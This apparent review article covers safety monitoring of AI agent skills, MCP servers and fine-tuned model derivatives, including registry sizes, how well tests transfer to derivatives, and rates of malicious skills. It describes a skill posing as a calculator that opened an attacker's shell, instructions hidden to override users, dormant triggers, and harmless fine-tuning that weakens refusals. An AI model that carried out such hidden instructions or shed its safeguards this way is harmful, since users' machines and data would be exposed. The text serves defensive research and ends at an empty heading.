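# Continuous safety monitoring of populations of AI components

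## What makes up a population of AI components

Continuous safety monitoring of AI components means repeatedly checking a large, changing collection of software parts for harm, for as long as people use them. These parts are the add-ons, tools and modified models that companies and individuals now assemble into AI products. A *component* is a part that someone makes and updates separately from the rest of the product. A *population* is all the components of a stated kind that are available or in use at a stated time, including all their versions. Developers worked out most of their safety methods on a single large model from one company, and those methods rely on assumptions that don't hold for assembled products.

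### Agents, skills, servers and derivatives

An *agent* is a program that gives a language model a goal and lets it work in steps, by running commands, reading and writing files, or calling outside services. The model picks each action and ordinary software carries it out. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, is an agent. Custom GPTs are also agents in a small way. They are versions of ChatGPT that users set up with their own instructions and files and can offer to others through OpenAI's store. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 755,297 custom GPTs. An agent that strangers can install or call is a component of any product that uses it.

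An *agent skill* is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads and follows with its user's permissions. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) introduced the format in October 2025, and it became an open standard that December. The Agent Skills standard requires only one file in the folder, SKILL.md, which contains a name, a description and the instructions. At startup the agent reads only the name and description of each skill. When a task matches a description, the agent reads the full instructions into the model's context, the text from which the model works, and follows them, running any bundled scripts as needed. The description therefore determines whether a skill gets used, and changing one English sentence in the file can change what the agent does.

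Anyone who can write instructions can make a skill, but a few sources account for many of them. *@skills* (2026) covers 56,245 skills, 51% of which are in fifteen repositories. The two largest repositories belong to aggregators, who re-host skills that other people wrote. The paper also counts official collections from service providers, including 138 skills from Amazon's cloud business and 92 from Google.

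An installed skill typically has the full privileges of the user's account, as Liu and colleagues describe, and needs little confirmation from the user. One skill they found, described as a calculator, contained a script that connected to an attacker's server and gave the attacker a command line on the user's machine. A skill's power still depends on the agent that loads it. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) point out that the same skill text can carry different capabilities under different host settings. They searched the text of 64,324 skills for signs of privileged actions, such as shell commands, network access or the use of credentials, and found at least one in 85%. The search detected only what the files mention, and a web address was enough to count.

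An *MCP server* is a program that offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common interface standard. Makers of these servers range from hobbyists to large software firms. Anthropic released the protocol in November 2024, and the Agentic AI Foundation, under the Linux Foundation, took it over a year later, according to *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026). A tool is a named operation, such as "find free meeting times", with a description and a list of the inputs it needs. The server sends its tool descriptions to the agent, the model chooses a tool and fills in the inputs, and the server's answer goes back into the model's context. A server can therefore do harm through both its code and the text it returns.

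Some of that code runs on the user's machine and some runs remotely. Liu and colleagues describe the remote part, which runs on separately administered machines. Kraishan (2026) describes the local part in *Same Name, Different Server*, warning that it runs with the user's credentials, network position and file system. In a complete sweep of the official registry on 22 August 2026, Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, found that 44% of servers were packages for local installation only, 50% were remote services only, and 5% came in both forms. The difference matters for monitoring because somebody can inspect the user's copy of a local package, but the user of a remote server has only its address.

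A *plugin* is an add-on that a particular application installs as one unit, and it may contain several skills or servers. This kind of packaging creates duplicate copies. For example, according to *@skills*, the payment company Stripe publishes the same six skills in a separate directory for each agent it supports.

*Derivatives* are models made from other models by fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples), merging, compression or similar changes. They depend on open-weight models, whose numerical parameters anyone can download. The main place to share them is Hugging Face, which hosted about two million models of all kinds by 2025. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) describes a new layer of intermediaries there who compress, fine-tune and repackage other developers' models. One such group, lmstudio-community, accounted for 16.4% of downloads of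 models less than a year old between August 2024 and August 2025, ahead of the Chinese developer DeepSeek at 9.6%. Switching an agent to a derivative changes its judgement in using every tool it already has, without adding tools or requiring new permissions.

### Registries and updates

A *registry* is a service that lists components and lets users find and install them. A marketplace or store is a registry with a shopfront, which may add rankings, reviews or its own selection of components.

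Registries differ in how skills get listed. Liu and colleagues drew their skills from two community registries, skills.rest and skillsmp.com, which mainly crawl public code repositories and index what they find. A skill can appear there without its maker submitting it, and neither registry vets what it lists. On ClawHub, the registry for the open-source agent OpenClaw, authors publish their skills themselves.

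The official MCP registry, which opened in preview in September 2025, lists servers but does not store their code. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, each entry gives the server's name, a description and a pointer to its code or running service, such as a package on npm or PyPI or a web address. The maintainers check that whoever publishes under a name controls the matching GitHub account or internet domain. They can remove spam and malicious entries by hand, but they leave code scanning to the package registries and downstream marketplaces. In its launch announcement, the Model Context Protocol (2025) project invited companies to build such marketplaces, and private lists for their own staff, on top of the official registry.

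To update an entry, the maker submits a new record with a new version number. The old record stays unchanged, and the maker cannot delete it, according to the project's Model Context Protocol FAQ page. But the operator of a remote server can replace the program at any time without changing its web address or the record. The record also doesn't list the server's tools, because the registry's format has no field for them. Kraishan found no tool definitions in the 72,606 version records he examined.

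Skills change even more informally. Their makers edit a text file, and users get the new text the next time their agents fetch it. In *Agent Skill Security*, Badhe and Tiwari (2026) follow a skill through authoring, storage, retrieval, selection, execution and later revision, and note that a revised skill can enter use without any human looking at it. A derivative is more like an ordinary download, because a user who keeps the old files still has the old model after its maker uploads new ones.

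### How large the populations are

Community registries indexed over 98,000 skills within three months of launch. The official MCP registry grew more than fivefold in 89 days, a period that *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) reconstructed from 120 saved copies of the listing. The widest search for MCP servers so far, in *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026), covered package registries, security-certificate logs, configuration files and 41 directories.

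| Collection | Date in 2026 | Count | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two community skill registries | January | 98,380 skills | Liu and colleagues |
| ClawHub | March | 33,399 skills | Xiong and Zhang |
| ClawHub | 22 June | 65,175 skills | Xiong and Zhang |
| ClawHub | 14 July | 68,096 skills | Xiong and Zhang |
| Official MCP registry | 30 April | 3,510 servers | Bharti |
| Official MCP registry | 28 July | 18,966 servers | Bharti |
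| Official MCP registry | 22 August | 24,135 servers | Afsar |
| MCP servers with any public trace | November | 332,130 remote addresses and 122,656 readable packages | Pouryousef and colleagues |

New listings on ClawHub peaked in March and had fallen to a fraction of that by May, but the MCP registry was still adding about 195 servers a day, net of removals, between mid-July and late August. Inspecting each of those servers for an hour would take two dozen people working full time. That estimate excludes new versions of old servers, of which the average entry in Kraishan's census had more than three. *MCP servers ranked by measured installs*, from the aggregator AgentMarketIndex, showed 78,140 listings on 5 December 2026, nearly all of them from the official registry. If this single source is right, the registry had more than tripled since August.

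These are counts of listings and addresses, many of which don't lead to a working server. Afsar drew 400 locally installed servers at random from the official registry and tried once to start each of them. Of these, 48.8% answered correctly, 37.5% failed to start or to complete the opening exchange, and most of the rest required credentials. Pouryousef and colleagues found that 101,363 of the remote addresses they collected let anyone connect and see the available tools. Together, those addresses offered 1.18 million tools.

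Use has grown faster than the listings suggest. Soria Parra and Delimarsky report that monthly downloads of the software kits for building MCP programs rose from over 90 million in November 2025 to over 700 million a year later. Automated build systems produce an unknown share of these downloads, so calls to tools are a better guide to use. The Agentic AI Foundation reports in *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) that calls from ChatGPT users in August 2026 were 98 times their January level. Use is also uneven. On ClawHub, the top tenth of skills drew 47% of all downloads.

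### How a developer assures a single model

After a company trains a large model, staff and outside testers normally test whether it gives real help with a cyberattack, whether it refuses harmful requests, and whether it deceives its users. The company then publishes the results in a report, often called a system card or model card. Finally, someone with the authority to block the release decides whether to release the model and with what restrictions.

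Testing a model before release works to the extent that four conditions hold. The model is fixed, so users get the same model that was tested. It has a known maker, who can explain it, repair it and answer for it. There are few enough models to count them and spend weeks on each. And there is a time before release when nobody outside has the model, so refusing to release it can still prevent all of the harm.

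No real model fits the description perfectly. Companies adjust the models they host without changing the product name, and a refusal has little effect once the weights have leaked. But a company knows when it changes its own model and can test it again. With an assembled product, the people who change the parts often have no contact with the people who test the whole, so the testers may not know that a part has changed.

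### An office agent with six parts

Suppose an accounting firm of forty people uses an agent to sort mail, prepare invoices and book meetings. The agent consists of a fine-tuned model, three skills and two MCP servers.

| Part | Maker | How a new version arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A small company fine-tuned an open-weight model on office letters; a volunteer compressed the result | The volunteer uploads new files a few times a year, and the firm chooses when to download them |
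| Invoice skill | A freelance bookkeeper | She edits it in her public repository, and the agent fetches the latest text every Monday |
| Minutes skill | A large software company | The company issues a release each month with a list of changes |
| Expenses skill | Unknown; the firm installed an aggregator's copy | The copy stays the same even when the author corrects the original |
| Calendar server | A volunteer who publishes a package on npm | The agent starts the newest version each morning |
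| Client-records server | A start-up, on its own machines | The start-up changes the program whenever it likes, at the same address |

On 1 September the firm's only technician tests the agent on fifty typical tasks, finds nothing wrong and approves it. By 1 December she is responsible for something else.

The client-records server fits the idea of a fixed object least well, because the technician never had a copy of its program and so cannot compare today's version with the one she tested. The calendar server changes too, but she can tell the agent to keep using the September version, although it would then miss later repairs.

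The listing for the expenses skill names the aggregator but not the maker. The aggregator did not write the skill and may not understand it. The model, by contrast, has three makers: the developer of the original, the company that fine-tuned it and the volunteer who compressed it. Possibly only the developer has published a safety report, and that report covers the original model.

The bookkeeper put the invoice skill in a public repository, a registry's crawler picked it up, and other firms installed it before anyone thought of inspecting it. Nobody had the chance to refuse the skill. The registry can remove its listing, but the file will stay in the repository. The minutes skill causes the least trouble because its maker is known and tests each release, though those tests did not include this firm's model or the four other parts.

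Counting versions doesn't work for the whole agent. If the five parts that change each go through four versions in a year, the office agent has 4⁵ = 1,024 possible versions. This firm will use at most sixteen of them, the first and one more after each of fifteen updates. Other firms with the same six parts will update on different days and in a different order, so a tester who wanted to cover all the customers would have to allow for any of the 1,024.

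App stores, package registries and drug-safety surveillance systems already monitor populations of products they did not make. App stores review applications before listing them. Package registries such as npm and PyPI let almost anyone publish immediately, and remove malicious packages when scanners, researchers or users find them. Drug-safety surveillance systems collect reports of suspected side effects from medicines already on sale, to look for harms that pre-approval trials were too small or too short to reveal.

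## Whether one safety test covers later versions and derivatives

When the accounting firm's technician leaves the office agent running after her September test, she relies on an argument that people seldom write out:

1. This component passed a safety test.
2. The component in use is the same component.
3. People use it under the conditions of the test.
4. Therefore the component in use is safe.

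The conclusion is too strong even for the component she tested. A test covers a finite list of requests, and passing it means only that few enough of the answers were bad. A more modest conclusion is that the component in use would pass the same test. Whether that follows depends mostly on the second premise, in which "the same" can mean at least four things.

### Four senses of "same"

Two components can share a name or an address and still be different programs. For example, the start-up can replace the program at the address of the firm's client-records server overnight. Components with different names can also be identical. The aggregator's copy of the expenses skill matched the original letter for letter on the day it was made.

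A model and its derivatives may share a version number, which is a label the maker chooses. For example, anyone can compress Llama 3.2, a small open-weight model from Meta, by storing each parameter in fewer bits. The copies usually keep "Llama 3.2" in their names, even though the number of bits can affect safety. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins et al., 2025) cites experiments in which 2-bit copies had more safety weaknesses than 4-bit or 8-bit ones.

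A copy of a component may have the same content hash as the tested version. A content hash is a short fingerprint that changes whenever the file changes, so a match is good evidence that the files are identical. But the same file can behave differently from one run to the next. When Fraser and colleagues sent a fine-tuned Llama model the same request for abuse aimed at Asian students more than once, one answer was a refusal and another was a string of xenophobic remarks. Language models choose each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. A hash also doesn't cover anything outside the file, such as a web page that a skill tells the agent to read. Requiring a matching hash can also be too strict, because even correcting a spelling mistake changes the hash.

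Finally, two components may behave the same, giving the same kind of answer to any request users might send. The argument depends on this sense of "same". But somebody has to test the second component to find out whether it behaves like the first, and then the first test is no longer needed.

The result also depends on the classifier that judges the answers. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small Qwen model on multiple-choice science questions. The model then answered many harmful requests with a single letter. Llama Guard, an automatic safety classifier, labelled many of those letters unsafe, and so counted the model's lost ability to answer as a loss of safety.

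Comparing a derivative's internals with its parent's can also miss a loss of safety. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) compared the internal pattern associated with refusing requests in several parent models and their derivatives. In one coding derivative of Qwen3-1.7B, the pattern was almost unchanged, with a similarity of 0.97 out of 1, but the derivative scored 13.5 points lower on safety than its parent.

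The third premise, about conditions, is also fragile. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) covers 17 model configurations and 20 styles of wording, and reports that safety results shifted with the wording of requests and with the settings that control how a model chooses words. There is no standard way to correct for this. When Fraser and colleagues raised one such setting, the temperature, from 0 to 0.7, their Llama models became more harmful on average, but their Mistral models showed no clear change. Han and Takahashi began every request with the same instructions, which included an order to refuse unsafe requests, so their test does not cover a firm that runs a model without such an order.

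### What harmless fine-tuning does to safety

Fine-tuned models are well suited to testing whether safety results carry over from a parent model to its derivative, because researchers can send both the same harmful requests and compare the scores.

Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Dolly and Alpaca, two public collections of everyday instructions with answers. They used versions with 14,624 examples each and no safety-related questions. They then sent every model the 440 unsafe requests of SORRY-Bench, a benchmark that covers 44 kinds of harm, and another model judged whether each answer gave real help. In every combination of model and data, the fine-tuned models helped with substantially more requests than their parents.

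The size of the increase varied with the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. The researchers repeated each fine-tuning run five times and changed only the seed. In the most extreme case, a Llama model fine-tuned for four passes through Dolly complied with 73% of the requests under one seed and 82% under another, a difference of about forty requests. Someone who repeats a published recipe therefore can't assume that the published safety score applies to the new model.

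Most of the increase in harmfulness seems to have come from new content in the examples. When Fraser and colleagues kept the questions but trained Llama on its own answers, it was much less harmful than when they used the original answers. GPT-4o-mini even became less harmful when they fine-tuned it through OpenAI's interface. They suspect that OpenAI adds its own safety measures there, which someone fine-tuning downloaded weights alone would not have.

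A year later, Vishnubhotla and colleagues at the same institute, Canada's National Research Council, got a milder result. They fine-tuned four models on five harmless datasets in four settings, for a total of 80 runs. Harmfulness generally rose during the first two passes through the data and then fell. By the last pass, when accuracy was highest and users would be most likely to keep the model, two models with eight billion parameters were about as safe as before fine-tuning, and a Qwen model with four billion was safer. Only Llama-3.2-1B, which the earlier team had also used, was less safe on average.

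The fine-tuning method also matters. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues, 2025) compared four parameter-efficient methods, which freeze the original weights and train a small add-on. LoRA and IA³ place the add-on inside the model's layers. Prompt-tuning and P-tuning learn a string of numbers that goes in front of the user's text. Across 235 variants of four models, the share of safe answers fell by an average of 2.58 points, which was not statistically significant.

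The changes behind that average varied widely. Their standard deviation was 3 points under IA³ and 11 under P-tuning, and only Gemma, Google's model, became significantly less safe on average. Safety changed significantly for five of the eleven kinds of harm and worsened for four of those, including child abuse content and privacy violations. The average also gives the four methods roughly equal weight, although 96% of the 49,982 add-ons the team found on Hugging Face used LoRA, one of the steadier methods. Weighting the average by the add-ons people make would probably show a smaller loss of safety than 2.58 points.

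LoRA does not always have a small effect on safety, though. In *HyperSafe* (2026), it raised the average rate of harmful answers from 1–5% to 19–31%. These studies used different models, data, requests and judges, so their results don't establish the size of the typical effect. But they do show that knowing a model was fine-tuned only on harmless data is not enough to predict how its safety will change.

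Part of the variation may come from the examples that originally taught the parent to refuse. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) tested this by building safeguards into Llama-2 with different sets of examples. One version learned from 5,000 examples that resembled the later fine-tuning data, and another from 5,000 that did not. Their harmfulness scores were 7.00% and 6.67% before fine-tuning, and 44.67% and 39.67% after the same fine-tuning on Alpaca. In one setting with an added defence, the gap was about ten points. A tester who saw only the scores before fine-tuning could not have told which parent's safeguards would last better.

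### Families of public derivatives

In most of these experiments, researchers made the derivatives themselves. Public derivatives come from many makers, and how they were made is often unknown. Many are also derived from other derivatives, forming family trees. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One of its trees starts from IBM's Granite 3.1 and contains 147 models in five generations. IBM's model has 18 direct children: 13 compressed copies and five fine-tunes. The other 128 derivatives all descend from two of those fine-tunes. If only IBM's original is safety-tested, most models in the tree are therefore at least two steps away from the tested model.

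Long chains of derived models matter less when measured by downloads. Longpre and colleagues found that 7% of downloads go to models derived two or more times. The figure covers 2,875 popular models that account for about half of all downloads, so it leaves out rarely downloaded models, where long chains may be more common.

Laufer and colleagues also compared models' metadata, such as licences, languages and tasks, and found that two fine-tunes of the same parent tend to resemble each other more than either resembles the parent. They did not measure safety, but if it followed the same pattern, a test of a sibling would be a better guide to a fine-tune's safety than a test of the parent.

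Han and Takahashi tested the safety of derivatives of a few public models. They began with a census of 2,688 derivatives of four small base models. A keyword filter kept 1,298 whose descriptions mentioned fine-tuning or safety, and a language model scored how well each description documented the work. The researchers then chose a varied handful of the high scorers themselves. Their main evaluation covers 14 models from two of the four families. Eleven are derivatives, two are the official versions that serve as references, and one is the raw Llama model from before Meta trained it to follow instructions.

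The researchers report an average safety loss of 4.9 points in the Llama group and none in the Qwen group. The Llama average includes the raw model, which scored 17.5 points below the reference. The seven true Llama derivatives lost an average of 3.1 points, mostly because Aegis, which its maker had trained on a content-safety dataset, lost 14.2. The four Qwen derivatives ranged from a loss of 13.5 points to a gain of 18.5. Small differences mean little here because the three language models that judged the answers often disagreed. They were unanimous on only 22% of about 280,000 answers checked, all from models with the researchers' safety patch.

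These results show that a public derivative can lose much of its parent's safety even when its description sounds reassuring, but not how often this happens, because the researchers chose the eleven derivatives for variety and good documentation. About a third of the models on Hugging Face have no description, by Laufer and colleagues' count, so they could not be selected. If careful makers write better descriptions, the selection makes derivatives look safer than they are. But the researchers also chose to include models whose makers had deliberately weakened the safeguards, which would have the opposite effect, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

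### What a sample of derivatives can establish

A tester needs a random sample to find out how often derivatives fail. Suppose she counts a derivative as failing if it gives harmful answers to more than 10% of a fixed list of requests. She tests 300 derivatives drawn at random from a complete list of a million and finds no failures.

If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this clean result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 1%. If more than 1% of the derivatives were failures, a sample of 300 would come out clean less than one time in twenty. For a clean sample of any reasonable size *n*, the upper limit on *p* is close to 3/*n*, because −ln 0.05 is about 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

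One per cent of a million is 10,000, so the clean sample is compatible with anywhere from zero to 10,000 failing derivatives. To lower the limit to 100, the tester would need a clean sample of about 30,000. The limit also covers only the failures that her test can detect. If the test misses one failing derivative in five, the limit rises from 1% to 1.25%. Even if the failure rate were very low, the accounting firm would not know from that rate whether its own model is one of the failures.

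A random sample from a fixed list remains valid even when its members share ancestry, but testers seldom sample that way. It is easier to pick a few well-known families and test many members of each, and relatives may pass or fail together. Suppose the 300 consist of 30 derivatives from each of ten randomly chosen families. If relatives always had the same result, the tester would have only ten independent observations, and finding no failures would put an upper limit of only 26% on the failure rate.

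When results within a family are only partly correlated, statisticians divide the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number tested per family and *ρ* is the correlation between relatives. With *m* = 30 and an assumed *ρ* of 0.2, the 300 derivatives provide about as much information as 44 independent ones, and the limit is roughly 7%.

How similarly derivatives in the same model family change depends on what the tester measures. Among Han and Takahashi's derivatives, changes in safety varied far more within each family than between the two families. Changes in refusal of harmless requests matched the family much more closely. On that measure, all four Qwen derivatives got worse, by 9 to 30 points, and no Llama derivative got worse by more than 2.

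The result also becomes less useful over time as developers build on new base models. If a popular new base model has weak safeguards, thousands of derivatives may inherit the weakness, and none of them were on the list when the tester drew her sample.

The way she draws the sample also changes the question that it answers.

| How the tester draws 300 derivatives | What a clean result limits | What it can easily miss |
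|---|---|---|
| Every derivative has an equal chance | The share of derivatives that fail | Problems in the few very popular models |
| Chance in proportion to downloads | The share of downloads that deliver a failing model | Problems in obscure models, even if there are many |
| Families first, then members of each | The share of derivatives that fail, after corrections for family size and correlation | Problems confined to families outside the draw |

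On Hugging Face, sampling models uniformly would give a very different sample from sampling them in proportion to downloads. Longpre and colleagues counted 1.88 million models, including originals. About a million of them had fewer than 200 downloads each and together made up 2.4% of all downloads. A tester who sampled uniformly would spend more than half her effort on these rarely downloaded models. On average, her sample of 300 would include fewer than one of the 2,875 popular models that make up half of all downloads. She might do better to test all 2,875 and sample the rest. Downloads are an imperfect measure of exposure, because one download may serve a single hobbyist or all of a company's customers.

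### How much of the parent's result carries over

One argument for applying a base model's test results to its derivatives is that most derivatives change little of the base. Vishnubhotla and colleagues note that parameter-efficient fine-tuning typically trains less than 1% of a model's parameters. The rest stay the same, including much of what makes the model refuse harmful requests. Taraghi and colleagues' scores suggest that the choice of base matters more than the average effect of fine-tuning. Before any fine-tuning, Llama gave safe answers to 94% of the harmful requests and Mistral to 55%, a gap many times larger than the average change after fine-tuning. The base models' scores would therefore help someone choose between an unknown derivative of Llama and one of Mistral.

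A capability test finding that a parent model can't give useful help with harmful requests will probably survive ordinary fine-tuning better than a refusal test finding that it declines them. *SafeTune* (2026) reports that fine-tuned models refused less than their references, but warns against reading this as new hazardous knowledge, because nobody had intentionally trained them on harmful data. A parent model that doesn't know how to make a nerve agent is unlikely to learn how from training on office letters.

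However, a small change to a model's file can produce a large change in its behaviour, so the parent's test results can be a poor guide to a derivative. Hsiung and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama-2 model, with their full set of safeguards, on 100 list-style examples from Alpaca, and its harmfulness score rose from 3.33% to 69.67%. A small change can also make a model safer. Han and Takahashi tested a Qwen derivative built for calling software tools, whose weights differed from its parent's by about 0.1% in the layer they measured. Its safety score was 18.5 points higher than the parent's, and its score for accepting harmless requests was 30 points lower.

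*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) concludes that evaluation does not transfer to derivatives, and that the gap widens with each generation. The experiments support the first claim if "transfer" means that the parent model's score guarantees the same result for each derivative. The parent's score is still useful as an estimate for a group of derivatives. The second claim is plausible, but none of these experiments compared a model's direct derivatives with the derivatives made from them.

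The original developer's safety report is a reason to choose that base model for the office agent, but the technician still needs to test the fine-tuned and compressed file that the firm runs. A few hundred harmful requests, each sent several times at the firm's usual temperature setting, would be enough to reveal a rise in harmful answers from 5% to 20%. If she also records the file's hash, she can check later whether the firm is still running the file she tested.

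## How many components are unsafe, and how wrong the counts can be

A failure rate depends on what the tester counts as a failure. Published rates for agent skills range from 0.16% to almost half, partly because researchers use words such as "unsafe" and "risky" for three different properties.

### Malicious, vulnerable and over-privileged

A component is *malicious* if somebody built it to do harm. It is *vulnerable* if its maker meant no harm but made a mistake that can cause harm or let an attacker in. It is *over-privileged* if it has more authority than its task needs, even if nobody misuses it. In the accounting firm's office agent, an invoice skill that secretly sent client records to a stranger would be malicious. A calendar server that took commands from anyone on the office network would be vulnerable. A minutes skill that could run any command on the computer, but only needed to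 write a document, would be over-privileged. The firm would delete the invoice skill, ask the calendar server's maker to fix it, and restrict the minutes skill.

Intent is hard to establish from a file, because harmful and harmless programs use the same operations. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that runs other programs, which a build script calls to assemble software and a backdoor calls to give an attacker control of the machine. Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) needed an extra category, "suspicious", in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* for skills whose intent they couldn't determine, such as those with unexplained hidden instructions.

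Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Maliciousness*, measured intent and authority separately in 6,309 skills from ClawHub and skillsmp.com. A language model read every file of each skill and listed what the skill could do. It also gave one score for signs of malicious intent and another for exposure, meaning how much damage the skill's abilities could do. It found that 4,431 skills (70%) had at least one powerful ability, such as running commands or reading passwords, and 1,621 (26%) had high or critical exposure. Only 338 (5.4%) scored high enough on intent to be judged suspicious or malicious, including 206 (3.3% of all the skills) judged malicious.

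| Verdict on intent | Low exposure | Medium | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 3,658 | 1,007 | 745 | 561 |
| Suspicious | 0 | 23 | 75 | 34 |
| Malicious | 0 | 0 | 52 | 154 |

A registry that checked only for malice would therefore pass 1,306 of the 1,621 most exposed skills. Not all of those are over-privileged, since a skill for managing servers may need to run commands. Deciding whether a skill has too much authority requires knowing how much it needs, and authors rarely document this. Only 770 of the 6,061 skills with readable headers listed any expected tools. The closest count of over-privileged skills is the 776 (12%) that the model classified as giving the agent authority beyond the task. Even this narrower group is almost four times as large as the malicious one.

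The malicious group might also be smaller than 206, depending on what counts as malicious. About a third of the skills with any sign of a threat were openly offensive tools, such as those security testers use to break into their clients' systems. Pandey and colleagues treat whether a registry should allow these tools as a question of policy.

To look for missed threats, reviewers read 140 randomly chosen skills labeled benign in full and found no threats. By the rule of three, up to about 2.1% of the 5,971 skills labeled benign could still be threats. That is about 126 skills, which would add more than a third to the 338 threats already found. The rates also don't describe either registry as a whole, because the researchers left out the most popular skills and the unused ones. Three of the five authors work for the company that makes the scanner, and no third party has evaluated the scanner.

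### How 98,380 skills became 157

The lowest widely cited rate, 0.16%, comes from Liu and colleagues, who collected 98,380 skills from skills.rest and skillsmp.com in January 2026. They counted a skill as malicious only if it both did something harmful, such as stealing passwords, and was built in a way that suggested deliberate abuse. They could not read every skill closely, so they narrowed the collection in three steps.

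They first searched every skill for 14 patterns known from earlier attacks. They used simple text rules to check the scripts for patterns such as code that downloads a program and runs it, and a language model to check the written instructions for attempts to override the user or hide something. This static analysis, which examines files without running them, flagged 4,287 skills, or 4.4%.

Next, they ran each flagged skill in an isolated container with fake passwords and keys. They activated it with its documented commands and with requests a language model wrote for it, and recorded its network connections and file access for up to 60 seconds. In 762 cases the skill did something suspicious, such as connecting to an address its description didn't mention.

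Finally, two researchers independently reviewed the logs and code of all 762 skills. They confirmed a skill as malicious only when both thought it at least probably was, and they confirmed 157. Most of the other 605 were harmless tools with good reasons for unusual behaviour, such as password managers.

Liu and colleagues call the 157 a lower bound. To estimate how many attacks they had missed, they reviewed 413 of the 4,130 flagged skills they had not confirmed. They judged 1.9% to be real attacks that needed more than one session to work, and 4.9% to be legitimate security tools. The other 93.2% contained "dormant triggers", conditions that never arose during the 60 seconds, such as a particular date or a company's real server.

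If all the dormant skills were malicious, the total would be about 4,080, or 4.1% of the collection. But then 95% of the skills flagged in the first step would be malicious. That is hard to believe because, according to the paper, static analysis can't reliably tell malice from ordinary function, and many harmless programs also act only under certain conditions. The true number is probably well below 4,080, though the study's results aren't enough to estimate by how much.

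The 94,093 skills that matched no pattern may also include attacks. The researchers examined 150 of them for use as harmless examples in another test, and replaced 12 on which they disagreed. Even if a random sample of 150 contained no malicious skills, nearly 1,900 of the 94,093 could still be malicious.

The count of 157 may also be too high. When Yang and colleagues reviewed the same 157 skills, they confirmed only 95 as malicious. They classed 34 as benign and excluded the other 28 as risky or suspicious. Their count would lower the rate from 0.16% to 0.10%.

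This is difficult to reconcile with the 99.6% precision that Liu and colleagues report for their method. They measured it on 150 of the 157 skills the method had identified as malicious and 150 harmless skills that had matched no pattern. The method's own labels therefore served as the correct answers for the malicious half, and the harmless half left out the difficult cases, which are harmless skills that look dangerous.

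One publisher made 85 of the 157 skills from a single template, each imitating a different brand. Without that publisher the rate would be 0.07%, so one person uploading or withdrawing a batch can double or halve the rate. The rate also covers only January. When the researchers collected skills again later in 2026, they found 12.6 times as many.

### Why other published rates are so much higher

*Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, examined 31,132 skills from the same two registries and flagged 26.1% of them as vulnerable. Of the 31,132 skills, 88.5% contained instructions but no scripts. The study counted any skill that matched a pattern for a weakness, without checking whether the suspicious part ever ran or whether anyone meant harm. The 26.1% is therefore a rate of possible vulnerability, and comparing it with 0.16% doesn't show which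 study was more accurate.

Rates also differ among scanners that are all meant to detect malicious skills. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports scanner results from ClawHub and from Skills.sh, a registry that indexes skills on GitHub. OpenClaw's scanner flagged 41.93% of ClawHub's skills, about eleven times the 3.79% that a scanner from the security company Socket flagged on Skills.sh. When the researchers ran Cisco's scanner on both registries, it flagged 16.74% of skills on ClawHub and 14.04% on Skills.sh, so most of the gap came from the scanners.

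Changing a scanner's threshold can have an equally large effect. Yang and colleagues collected about 84,500 reports from SkillSpector, a scanner made by NVIDIA that ClawHub uses. The reports contained at least a low-level warning for 91.4% of skills, a high-level warning for 50.4%, and a recommendation not to install for 45.8%. The language model inside a scanner also affects its accuracy. On the skills from Liu and colleagues' study, Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard had an F1 score of 0.16 with one model and 0.79 with another. F1 combines precision and sensitivity on a scale from 0 to 1.

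The results also depend on the unit counted. On Skills.sh, at least one scanner flagged 19% of skills, but 46% of repositories contained a flagged skill, since a repository with many skills has more chances to trigger an alarm. Duplicates can also inflate counts. One public collection of 703 malicious skills shrank to 193 when Yang and colleagues removed identical copies.

| What the study counted | Share | Population | Source |
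|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious behaviour, confirmed by running the skill and by two reviewers | 0.16% | 98,380 skills on two registries | Liu and colleagues |
| A language model's verdict of malicious | 3.3% | 6,309 skills on two registries | Pandey and colleagues |
| Flags from Socket's scanner | 3.8% | Skills.sh | Holzbauer and colleagues |
| Any pattern of vulnerability | 26.1% | 31,132 skills on two registries | *Agent Skills in the Wild* |
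| Flags from OpenClaw's scanner | 41.9% | ClawHub, March | Holzbauer and colleagues |
| SkillSpector's advice not to install | 45.8% | ClawHub, later in 2026 | Yang and colleagues |

Many flagged skills look less suspicious in the context of the repository they came from. Holzbauer and colleagues took 2,887 skills that both Cisco's scanner and their own language-model analysis had flagged, and compared each with the rest of its GitHub repository. Only 15 of them, or 0.52%, still looked suspicious. A skill that handles passwords, for example, is less alarming inside a well-documented project for managing passwords.

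The 0.52% is a share of the flagged cases examined, though readers of the paper's abstract could easily take it as a share of all 238,180 skills in the study. The method also counts a convincing repository as evidence of good faith, but an attacker can write one. Two reviewers checked 18 of the flagged repositories and found all of them benign, but a sample that small is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 15%.

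### What three scanners found on one registry

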